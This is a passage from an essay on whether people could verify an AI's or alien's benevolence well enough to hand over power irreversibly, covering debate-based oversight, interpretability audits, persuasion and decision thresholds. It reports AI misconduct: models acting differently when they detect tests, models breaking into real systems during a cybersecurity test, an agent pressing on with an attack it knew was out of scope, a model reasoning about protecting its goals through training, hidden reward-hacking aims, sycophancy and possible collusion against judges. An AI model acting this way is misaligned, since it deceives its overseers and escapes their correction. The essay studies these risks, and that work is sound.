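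Using AI only for practical work and leaving philosophy to humans may not avoid the problem. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise says that before people could safely defer to AIs, the AIs would need to be competent at "philosophically loaded" work and reason well where they get little or no feedback.

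### Agreement among several developers' AIs

The essay also suggests that governments might hand over power only if AIs from several leading developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all agreed on the plan. Human and AI investigators would make sure the systems were not colluding. Bentham's Bulldog proposes this mainly to stop one company or government from using its own AI to take control. In his follow-up, he also treats agreement as evidence of truth. He argues that if AIs trained in very different ways reached the same answers, people could trust those answers.

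Agreement among AIs is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes, as with Goldman's guru and his disciples. Suppose three AIs each answer 80 per cent of hard yes-or-no moral questions correctly. If their errors are independent, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8³ / 0.2³ = 64 in favour of the answer they give. Now suppose that a shared flaw leads all three to the same wrong answer on one question in ten, and that their other errors are independent. Each AI is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the ratio is only about 6. One AI alone would provide a ratio of 4, so consulting the other two would add little, and a fourth with the same flaw would not help.

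Developers train their systems on much of the same human writing and use similar methods, so the systems are likely to share flaws. One reader posted an AI system's criticism of the essay, which included the objection that AIs trained on similar data may share blind spots or coordinate in secret. If human philosophers had graded all the systems, the systems might also share whatever mistakes appeal to human philosophers.

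Disagreement among the AIs would be more informative than agreement. If three able AIs gave conflicting answers to a question about population ethics, at least two would be wrong, and people would know not to act on any of them yet. Shulman's plan could also make agreement more useful, because developers would deliberately make the systems reason differently. But systems that draw on the same human texts might still inherit the same false assumption, even if they reason differently.

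### How an AI differs from an alien

People could examine an AI in ways that an alien probably would not allow. They could copy it and expose a thousand copies to different temptations. They could also return it to an earlier state and repeat a test with one detail changed, such as whether anyone seems to be watching. Unlike an alien, the AI would not remember the first attempt. These tests would still miss an impostor that always behaved as a benevolent AI would. To help estimate what share of impostors never slip, developers could deliberately build AIs with bad aims and count how many passed. The estimate might be too low, because impostors built for the purpose might be easier to catch than ones that arose by accident.

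People can also look inside an AI. Sutton told Patel that a designed intelligence is one whose workings people understand, while Patel described AIs as entities people don't fully understand. Patel's description fits current systems better, because developers design the training process but not the billions of numbers it sets. They can read all these numbers without knowing what most of them do. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might be more trusted than humans in negotiations because others could inspect their "source-code", but inspection only reassures people who can interpret what they see.

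Sober's argument from shared ancestry is no more help with AIs than with aliens, but AIs do learn from human writing. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to pick up many human intuitions this way, and notes that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad. Learning from human writing explains why an AI's statements resemble a kind person's. It is weaker evidence that the two care about the same things, because an AI could learn to make such statements without caring.

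Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether an AI that could not feel pain might fail to see why pain is bad. If so, he says, people should build conscious AIs to do moral philosophy. People who cared only about wisdom would then also have to verify that an AI was conscious, as Shiller's supporters do.

The biggest difficulty in judging whether an AI is benevolent is that people train it to seem good, rewarding answers they approve of and discouraging those that alarm them. Suppose that, without such training, a benevolent system would act kindly in 90 per cent of tests and any other system in 30 per cent. The benevolent system would be 3 times as likely to act kindly. If training raised these figures to 99 and 95 per cent, it would be only about 1.04 times as likely, and a kind act would be almost no evidence of benevolence. Nobody would have trained the aliens to please humans, so kindness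 by human standards would be more surprising in them and therefore better evidence, unless they had studied humans in order to deceive them.

Training might still make an AI good. Patel compared it to the way parents teach children to be honest by praising and correcting them, and many children do become honest. If training works similarly, developers would have good reason to expect benevolence before running any tests. But that reason would come from knowing how their training affects an AI's values, and the AI's good manners would add little to it.

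Training also passes on the trainers' mistakes. If most Pennsylvania Quakers of 1688 had been able to train an AI until its moral advice seemed sensible to them, they would probably have trained it to tolerate slavery. An AI that wrote the antislavery Germantown petition would have looked faulty to them. In the podcast, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. But rewarding weird conclusions would also reward mistakes, and developers cannot always tell which conclusions are mistaken.

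An AI's character can also change after people have verified it. One reader argued that the states and companies that control AIs can rewrite them completely, so handing power to AIs could let these owners capture every institution in society. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs swayed by such owners presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that if a state did make its AIs virtuous, it was unclear why their decisions would be bad. The reader answered that the owners could make AIs virtuous to encourage people to hand over power, and then seize control, because they hold "the keys to their minds". Nobody could retrain Williams's aliens, so people who had somehow established that the aliens were good would not have this worry. People who trusted an AI would also have to trust everyone who could alter it.

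## What tests of AI systems show about recognising good values

Nobody can run experiments on Williams's aliens, but researchers have experimented for several years on AI systems and the people who judge them. They have asked people to rate an AI's moral judgments against a human's, had weak judges assess debates between stronger debaters, and looked for hidden aims in AI systems' behaviour and inner workings. The systems in these studies fall well short of superintelligence, but the human judges would be no wiser if they met a superior being, so the mistakes they make now are informative.

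### High marks for moral advice

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test. A machine would pass if people could not tell its moral remarks from a human's. In a comparative version, it would pass if people thought its remarks were at least as good as a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tested GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, on modified forms of both versions in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024).

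Researchers recruited a representative sample of 299 US adults and analysed the answers of 286. Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why some act was or was not wrong, without knowing that GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other. They tended to rate whoever wrote GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but not more compassionate. Once they were told that a computer had written half the passages, 80 per cent of them correctly identified the computer's passage in most pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. It may have failed because its answers were suspiciously good.

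These ratings show how people react to moral prose, but they don't show that its author is wise. Half of the acts were clearly wrong, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint, and the rest were breaches of manners, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A foolish adviser who wrote well would condemn the robbery as firmly as a wise one. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes the ratings to the AI's style.

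A later study used harder questions and a stronger human rival, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, a later model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the AI's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

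Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. They showed its advice and his to online participants, business students, and a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, who ought to be harder to impress. Overall, the judges preferred the AI's advice in 57 per cent of choices. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but the panel was too small for this to show a clear preference.

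If ethics experts do not prefer a distinguished philosopher's advice to a machine's, the machine may be as wise as the philosopher, or the experts may be unable to tell. The study cannot show which, because nobody had a list of correct answers to the dilemmas.

Ratings also depend on who people think is speaking. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 73 per cent of participants who had not yet seen any advice said they would rather hear from a human. Among participants who read both pieces of advice, 53 per cent preferred the human's when they knew which was which, compared with 46 per cent when they didn't. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people agreed less with a moral judgment if they believed an AI had made it, whether or not one had. The study used old GPT-3.5 models, but its finding concerns human prejudice more than model quality.

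People also gave higher ratings for quality and trust to an AI that flattered them, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), although talking to it made them less willing to repair a quarrel. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. Participants found the AI much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. The AI endorsed what they were doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. The more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was.

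One kind of test needs no list of correct answers. If a judge gives opposite answers to two questions that mean the same thing, at least one answer is wrong, though someone who read only one of them would not see the inconsistency. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which AI models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes", even when a change of wording had reversed what "no" meant. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could shift when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

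If a model contradicts itself on 20 out of 100 such pairs of questions, at least 20 of its 200 answers must be wrong, so it can be right at most 90 per cent of the time. This is close to the independent check that McGrath was looking for, but it can only show that a judge is unreliable, because a being that always put order before freedom could pass without contradicting itself.

### Persuasion and trust

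A superior being could argue well for a false conclusion, and AI systems are already more persuasive in writing than elite human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to try to change people's minds about political issues in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

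The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false.

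Humans could therefore ask a superior being to keep its arguments short and slow. This might remove the advantage of volume, though it would not make false claims less persuasive. Waiting might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes, and a being that lived among humans could repeat its arguments for years.

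ChatGPT's advice swayed people's judgments about sacrificing one life to save five, whether or not it came with a reason, according to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

People can learn which advisers to trust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the correct answer in some groups and for the wrong one in others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the truthful AI 67 per cent of the time and on the misleading one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the misleading AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the truthful one 38 per cent, though Jones and colleagues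 treat the two as equally persuasive.

In these figures, a person's trust in the AI was evidence of its truthfulness only when the person received feedback. With feedback, a decision to follow the AI had a likelihood ratio of 0.67 / 0.21, or about 3, in favour of the AI being truthful. Without feedback, the ratio was 0.38 / 0.48, or about 0.8, so trust was no sign of truthfulness. Feedback let people check the AI's advice against the facts, and people who took moral advice from the aliens would mostly lack such a check.

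### Weaker judges of stronger debaters

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems debate to help a human or a weaker AI judge their answers. Researchers have since tested whether true claims are easier to defend than false ones, mostly on questions whose answers they already knew.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements instead.

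One reason may be that a lone adviser controls what the judge sees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in an earlier experiment arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Williams's humans are in this position, since they hear only from the aliens who want to remove them. They would do better to find a rival civilisation willing to argue the other side.

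Even with a debate, accuracy was only 57.6 per cent, which gives a judge's verdict a likelihood ratio of 0.576 / 0.424, or about 1.4. Groups of people did better when the researchers weighted their votes, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The researchers also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but chance could easily explain the difference.

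When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Debate also helped weaker AI models as judges less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, possibly by chance.

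In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The criticism improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where it didn't help, judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and stop checking for themselves. One round of criticism produced nearly all of the benefit.

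A judge too weak to check anything is easier to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a judge model that had to answer in fewer than fifty words, without working through the problem first. It was much less robust than a normal judge, and a critic could sway it by inventing quotations or falsely accusing its opponent of misreading the question. Extra rounds of debate helped this judge more than they helped a stronger one, but it started from a lower level.

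The size of the gap between judge and debater matters too. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured it with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. On one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. This is encouraging for judges that can keep improving. But Engels and colleagues estimated that at a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7 per cent of the time, and less often against stronger systems. A coin toss would pick the right side of a single debate half the time. The estimate already assumes that people divide the gap into the best number of steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

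In all of these studies, the researchers could count the judges' mistakes because one answer was known to be correct, such as whether a program passed its tests. Nobody can count mistakes this way when the question is whether peace is worth the loss of a culture. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned its answers from a professional ethicist. But it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical theories.

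This also makes it hard to tell whether a moral debate is working. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. To run that test on moral questions, people would already need to know which answers were wrong. Debate may therefore help most with the factual parts of a moral case, such as the aliens' claim that human prejudices are incurable.

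### Conduct in and out of tests

Bostrom feared that a system might behave well only while people were testing it. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested, would make this possible. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. In random pairs of one test and one ordinary transcript, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for humans.

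Under the limit that Santos-Grueiro proved, a system that recognised tests three-quarters of the time could be up to 51 percentage points more likely to misbehave outside them, though the proof does not show that any system does this. Some evidence suggests that knowing about tests improves a model's conduct in them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of testing procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Their scores may have risen without any change in how they would treat a real user.

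Believing that a situation is a test can also make conduct worse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

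These models did harm partly because they did not take the situation seriously, unlike Bostrom's impostor, which acts well because it suspects that someone is watching. Someone who sorted all badly behaved systems into impostors and open enemies would have missed these models. A superior being might similarly mean no harm to anyone it considered real, but be careless about whether humans were real.

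Good conduct during training is also hard to interpret, because training can change a system's aims and the system may act to influence that change. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones.

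If a system reasons in this way, its developers cannot assume that its behaviour in training shows what its aims are, because it might behave well to keep those aims whether they are good or bad. Apollo learned about GLM-5.3's motive by reading its reasoning, since its actions alone could have fitted more than one motive.

An AI system's conduct can also vary with the situation when no deception is involved. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. When it advised a person on how much to give, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as human advisers did. Someone who had read only its direct answers would have expected much more demanding advice. Maier and colleagues conclude that a model's output depends on both the model and the person using it, so testers need to watch it in real conversations.

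### Looking inside

An AI's written reasoning can reveal more than its actions. Großmann quotes an AI agent that took part in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but it also noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and decided to continue. This is a small example of how a system can know what others would object to without caring about it. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a system reaches a decision, and training a system to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning can teach it to hide them.

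Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by working out what the numbers inside a model represent. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested such methods by training a model to pursue a secret aim for other people to find. The model tried to get high scores from the scoring system that developers use in training, even by exploiting that system's mistakes. For example, they taught it that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it would add chocolate where it did not belong.

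Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it, as a member of the public would. The result is good evidence that people can sometimes discover an aim that a system does not reveal, and that access to the system matters. It is weaker evidence about aims in general, because the test used only one model, and its training data contained documents about the very habits the teams were looking for. Williams's aliens would have no training data to search, and humans would be in the fourth team's position.

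Researchers can also change a model's internal state to see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found internal patterns associated with treating a situation as artificial. Suppressing them made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This suggests that some of its good conduct had depended on detecting that it was being tested, which a count of its good actions could not have revealed. However, the method works only for patterns that researchers have found, and they cannot list all of a model's goals.

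In *Black Box Deployed*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025) argues that AI systems are too opaque for the old demand that a moral machine's reasoning be fully transparent. He proposes ten criteria, mostly about observable behaviour, such as whether a system responds to the details of a situation and accepts correction. His main example is a driverless bus. The criteria are a reasonable way to judge a bus, which has to act acceptably on ordinary roads but need not care about its passengers. They would not distinguish a benevolent being from an impostor that met all ten.

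### Whether alignment can be verified

Großmann argued in November 2026 that nobody will ever be able to verify alignment once and for all. Part of the argument comes from computer science. For AI systems that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable whether a system will always meet a given alignment requirement, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly in every case. For simpler neural networks the question is decidable but NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that answers it quickly in every case. Großmann also cites a result much like Santos-Grueiro's about the limits of finite testing.

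These results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and do not show that any particular system is impossible to verify. Likewise, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, yet in 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They succeeded because they had written the program with the proof in mind.

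The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had defended a similar approach for AI in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They proposed that powerful AIs should write programs together with proofs that the programs are safe. People would need to trust only a simple proof checker, and could refuse to run any program without a proof. The theorems that Großmann cites do not rule this out, because people would not have to check arbitrary systems. But nobody has built a generally intelligent system this way, and the most capable current models come from training that produces no such proof.

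The other part of Großmann's argument is harder to answer. As with interactive proofs, people would need an exact statement to check, but they disagree about values, change their minds, and may change them because of the AI. If a system gradually persuaded people to accept its conduct, it might come to meet their standards without improving. seL4 avoided these problems because it was checked against a written formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs could establish that a system would never launch a missile without permission, which is worth knowing, but not that it was benevolent.

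The argument is strongest against people who want a guarantee about an AI's values, but it does not show that confidence in those values can never be reasonable. Großmann also accepts that AI systems can meet narrow requirements under restricted conditions, and treats alignment as a useful way to control risk. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust imperfect evidence, which depends partly on how well results from the tested systems apply to others.

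### From present systems to much more capable ones

Of the findings from these tests, those about human judges should carry over best to more capable systems. If people give high marks to a fluent adviser, trust one that agrees with them, and miss false claims in a fast argument, a more capable adviser will be able to exploit these weaknesses at least as well. Studies of current systems can therefore already show that popular approval is poor evidence of moral wisdom. They are less informative about how wise a future system would be, since a wise adviser might also receive high marks.

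Some of the tests that current models fail will probably stop being useful before passing them becomes good evidence of good values. A more capable model should be less likely to change its moral verdict when someone relabels the options, but it could improve in this way by becoming more consistent, without becoming wiser or kinder. It would probably also get better at recognising tests, even as people tried to make them more realistic.

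Debate experiments show what happens when judges can follow most of an argument and the debaters really oppose each other, so they leave open whether humans could judge beings far beyond them. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. They also base their estimates for larger gaps in ability on trends measured in existing models, and nobody knows whether those trends continue to the point where a judge cannot understand the subject at all.

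Audits are easier to interpret when they find something. If investigators discover that a system has a bad aim, that finding holds for that system whatever future systems are like. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how often the audit would miss a bad aim. Suppose an audit detects 90 per cent of hidden bad aims and never raises a false alarm. A clean result is then 1 / 0.1 = 10 times as likely if the system has no bad aim as if it has one. If a more capable system could hide its aims well enough to be caught only 30 per cent of the time, this likelihood ratio would fall to 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

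Developers could measure the new detection rate by planting aims in a system of that ability, but they would have to build the system first. They could repeat the measurement on a series of systems, each only slightly more capable than the last. This would give some warning if audits were getting worse, unless the ability to hide aims improved suddenly between one system and the next.

Interpretability could also improve faster than models' ability to hide their aims. Researchers have found traces of aims and of evaluation awareness inside current models, so people need not judge them by conduct alone. As models become larger and stranger, though, people will probably rely on other AI systems to interpret them. They would then be like the weak judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who benefited from an expert critic only when they checked its claims.

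## How much assurance an irreversible replacement would need

People asked to agree to humanity's removal could not expect to be certain about the aliens, so they would have to decide how much confidence was enough. Kant considered a similar case, in which an inquisitor wants to execute a heretic because of a revealed doctrine. He asked whether the inquisitor was as convinced of the doctrine "as is required for daring to destroy a human being on its basis" (quoted in Bernard, 2015, *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*).

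A simple calculation gives a first answer. Let *G* be how much better things would turn out if people accepted the proposal and the beings were right, and *L* how much worse if they accepted and the beings were wrong, both compared with refusing. If *p* is the probability that the beings are right, accepting does more good than harm on average only if:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

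If *L* is 90 and *G* is 10, people need to be more than 90 per cent confident. If the two are equal, they need to be more than 50 per cent confident, which is why a 51 per cent chance was just enough in Cowen's wager with the Earth. They need this confidence in the verdict itself, because benevolent beings can be wrong. If someone is 95 per cent sure that the aliens are benevolent, and thinks benevolent aliens would be right about this nine times in ten, their *p* is only about 86 per cent, so they should refuse when *L* is 90 and *G* is 10.

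Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) begins with a calculation of the same form. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. *L* is 40 years and *G* is 1,360, so launching raises life expectancy if the chance of success is more than about 3 per cent. Many people would want better odds, because they value the first 40 years more than the last 40. But with the degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics, the chance needed in this simple comparison rises only to about 7 per cent.

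Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. By that standard, people should never agree to their own removal, because they would lose their remaining 40 years even if the aliens were right. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but the comparison doesn't fit removal, which would kill people even if it went as planned. *G* must therefore consist of benefits to others, and humans might have only the aliens' word for how large those benefits are.

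### Promises that lower the bar

Suppose the aliens say that the gain will be 1,000 instead of 10. The confidence needed falls from 90 per cent to 90 / 1,090, or about 8 per cent. If they promise a million, it falls below a hundredth of 1 per cent. This looks wrong, because an impostor can name a large number as easily as an honest being can. The promise gives people no new reason to believe the aliens, yet by this calculation they should now accept a proposal they think is almost certainly mistaken.

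Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

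Pascal's first reply was sensible. He thought there might be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would repay him tenfold, but a much smaller chance of being repaid 2,000 times over. If people gave the aliens' promise of 10 a 50 per cent chance, and likewise found the promise of 1,000 a hundred times less credible, they would give the larger promise a 0.5 per cent chance, far below the 8 per cent needed.

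However, people are protected against every promise only if their confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is hard to explain why it should. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few symbols can describe an enormous number, so a claim can grow vastly without becoming much more complicated. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which makes a claim less probable the more people it says one person can affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this might penalise claims that are probable enough to act on.

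*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue. Pascal gives a formula in which his confidence in the mugger's promise falls as the number of happy days promised rises. The mugger answers that a huge crowd of colleagues is silently making the same promise, which makes the expected value of paying infinite. Pascal changes his formula, and the mugger accuses him of making up probabilities to justify keeping his wallet.

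Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that refusing might also bring a great reward. For every mugger who would reward Pascal for paying, there may be an unseen one who would reward him for keeping his money, and the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, some enormous good might depend on humanity's survival. But the possibilities cancel out only if they are about equally likely. Aliens who had cured diseases and kept their promises for a century would have given people some reason to think their story was more likely than the alternative.

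**Limits on value and risk.** Another approach is to change how people weigh large gains. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of doing this has a serious drawback. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

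Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends continuing to the last ticket. A timid theory allows the person to stop at some point, even though the next ticket offers a vastly greater prize at almost the same odds. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

One timid theory puts an upper limit on value. If no gain could count for more than 270 on the scale used here, the confidence needed could never fall below 90 / 360, or 25 per cent, whatever the aliens promised. But Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of helping people would then depend on how much good already existed elsewhere, even in galaxies nobody could reach. Singer would presumably reject the limit too. When Cowen asked him, on Conversations with Tyler, whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if there were many intelligent aliens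 forever out of reach, he said it would be "just the same loss".

Other philosophers suggest ignoring very small probabilities. This would help Pascal, but not the people facing the aliens, because 8 per cent is not very small. Most people would refuse to board a plane with an 8 per cent chance of crashing.

Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion, which they call fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it is worse, since the right choice today may then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also doubts that we should trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise argues that no theory can satisfy all the intuitions against fanaticism.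 If they are right, aliens with any chance of telling the truth could always promise enough to justify the replacement.

**Outlandish claims.** Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks that people may ignore a promise if it could come true only in a world very unlike the one they believe they live in. They may walk away from a stranger who offers to save a quadrillion lives by magic, but they should not ignore a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles next week, because snow there is improbable rather than outlandish. This rule would be of little use once the aliens had landed, since people would already have had to accept that such beings exist and can cross space. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who relies on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

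The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's simpler answer, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), is that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when the values are huge. He compares it to a tool that breaks in such cases. People would still have to decide about the aliens, though, and would need another way to choose how much confidence to require.

A modest precaution would be to exclude from *G* any benefit that people know about only from the beings who want them to accept. If humans could independently confirm a gain of only 10, they would require 90 per cent confidence even if the aliens promised a million. An impostor could then not win acceptance just by promising more, though humans might also turn down an honest offer of enormous value.

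### What waiting is worth

The threshold assumes that people must accept now or never. If they can wait, they may have good reason to do so even when they are confident enough to accept.

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible decision, such as whether to clear a forest. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that a government may know what crops the land would produce but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. A government that waits can still clear the forest later, but it cannot get a cleared forest back.

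Suppose people are 95 per cent confident that the aliens are right, *G* is 10 and *L* is 90. Accepting now is worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 90) = 5 on average. Suppose also that further study would expose half of all mistaken verdicts and never lead people to reject a correct one. If they study first and then accept unless they find a mistake, the average result is (0.95 × 10) − (0.025 × 90) = 7.25. Waiting is better unless the delay would destroy more than about 24 per cent of the gain.

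Waiting has this value only if people can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD chapter notes. A sceptic who believes that no further evidence could distinguish benevolent aliens from flawless impostors may therefore have a reason to refuse, but has no reason to ask for more time. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when governments postpone action on global warming and the planet gets warmer.

Bostrom finds something similar when he allows AI safety to improve over time. The best delay in his model is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Very slow progress can be a reason to launch sooner, because people continue to die while researchers learn little. He also models a series of safety tests and concludes that people should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

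His imaginary tests are crude. A system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes 80 per cent of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, in favour of the safer system. Such tests would help people avoid terrible systems, but people would need many of them to show that a fairly safe system was safe enough.

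### Trust in stages

People may not learn much about the aliens by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument for delaying land development assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead. But people may have to let the aliens govern something to find out how they govern.

People could hand over control in stages. The aliens might first advise a city, then run it for ten years, then reform one institution in a country that had voted for the change and could vote to reverse it. People would have less to lose at each stage than if they handed over everything at once, so they would need less confidence. If they could gain about as much as they could lose from a trial, they would need to be only a little more than 50 per cent confident. They would also learn from each stage before deciding on the next.

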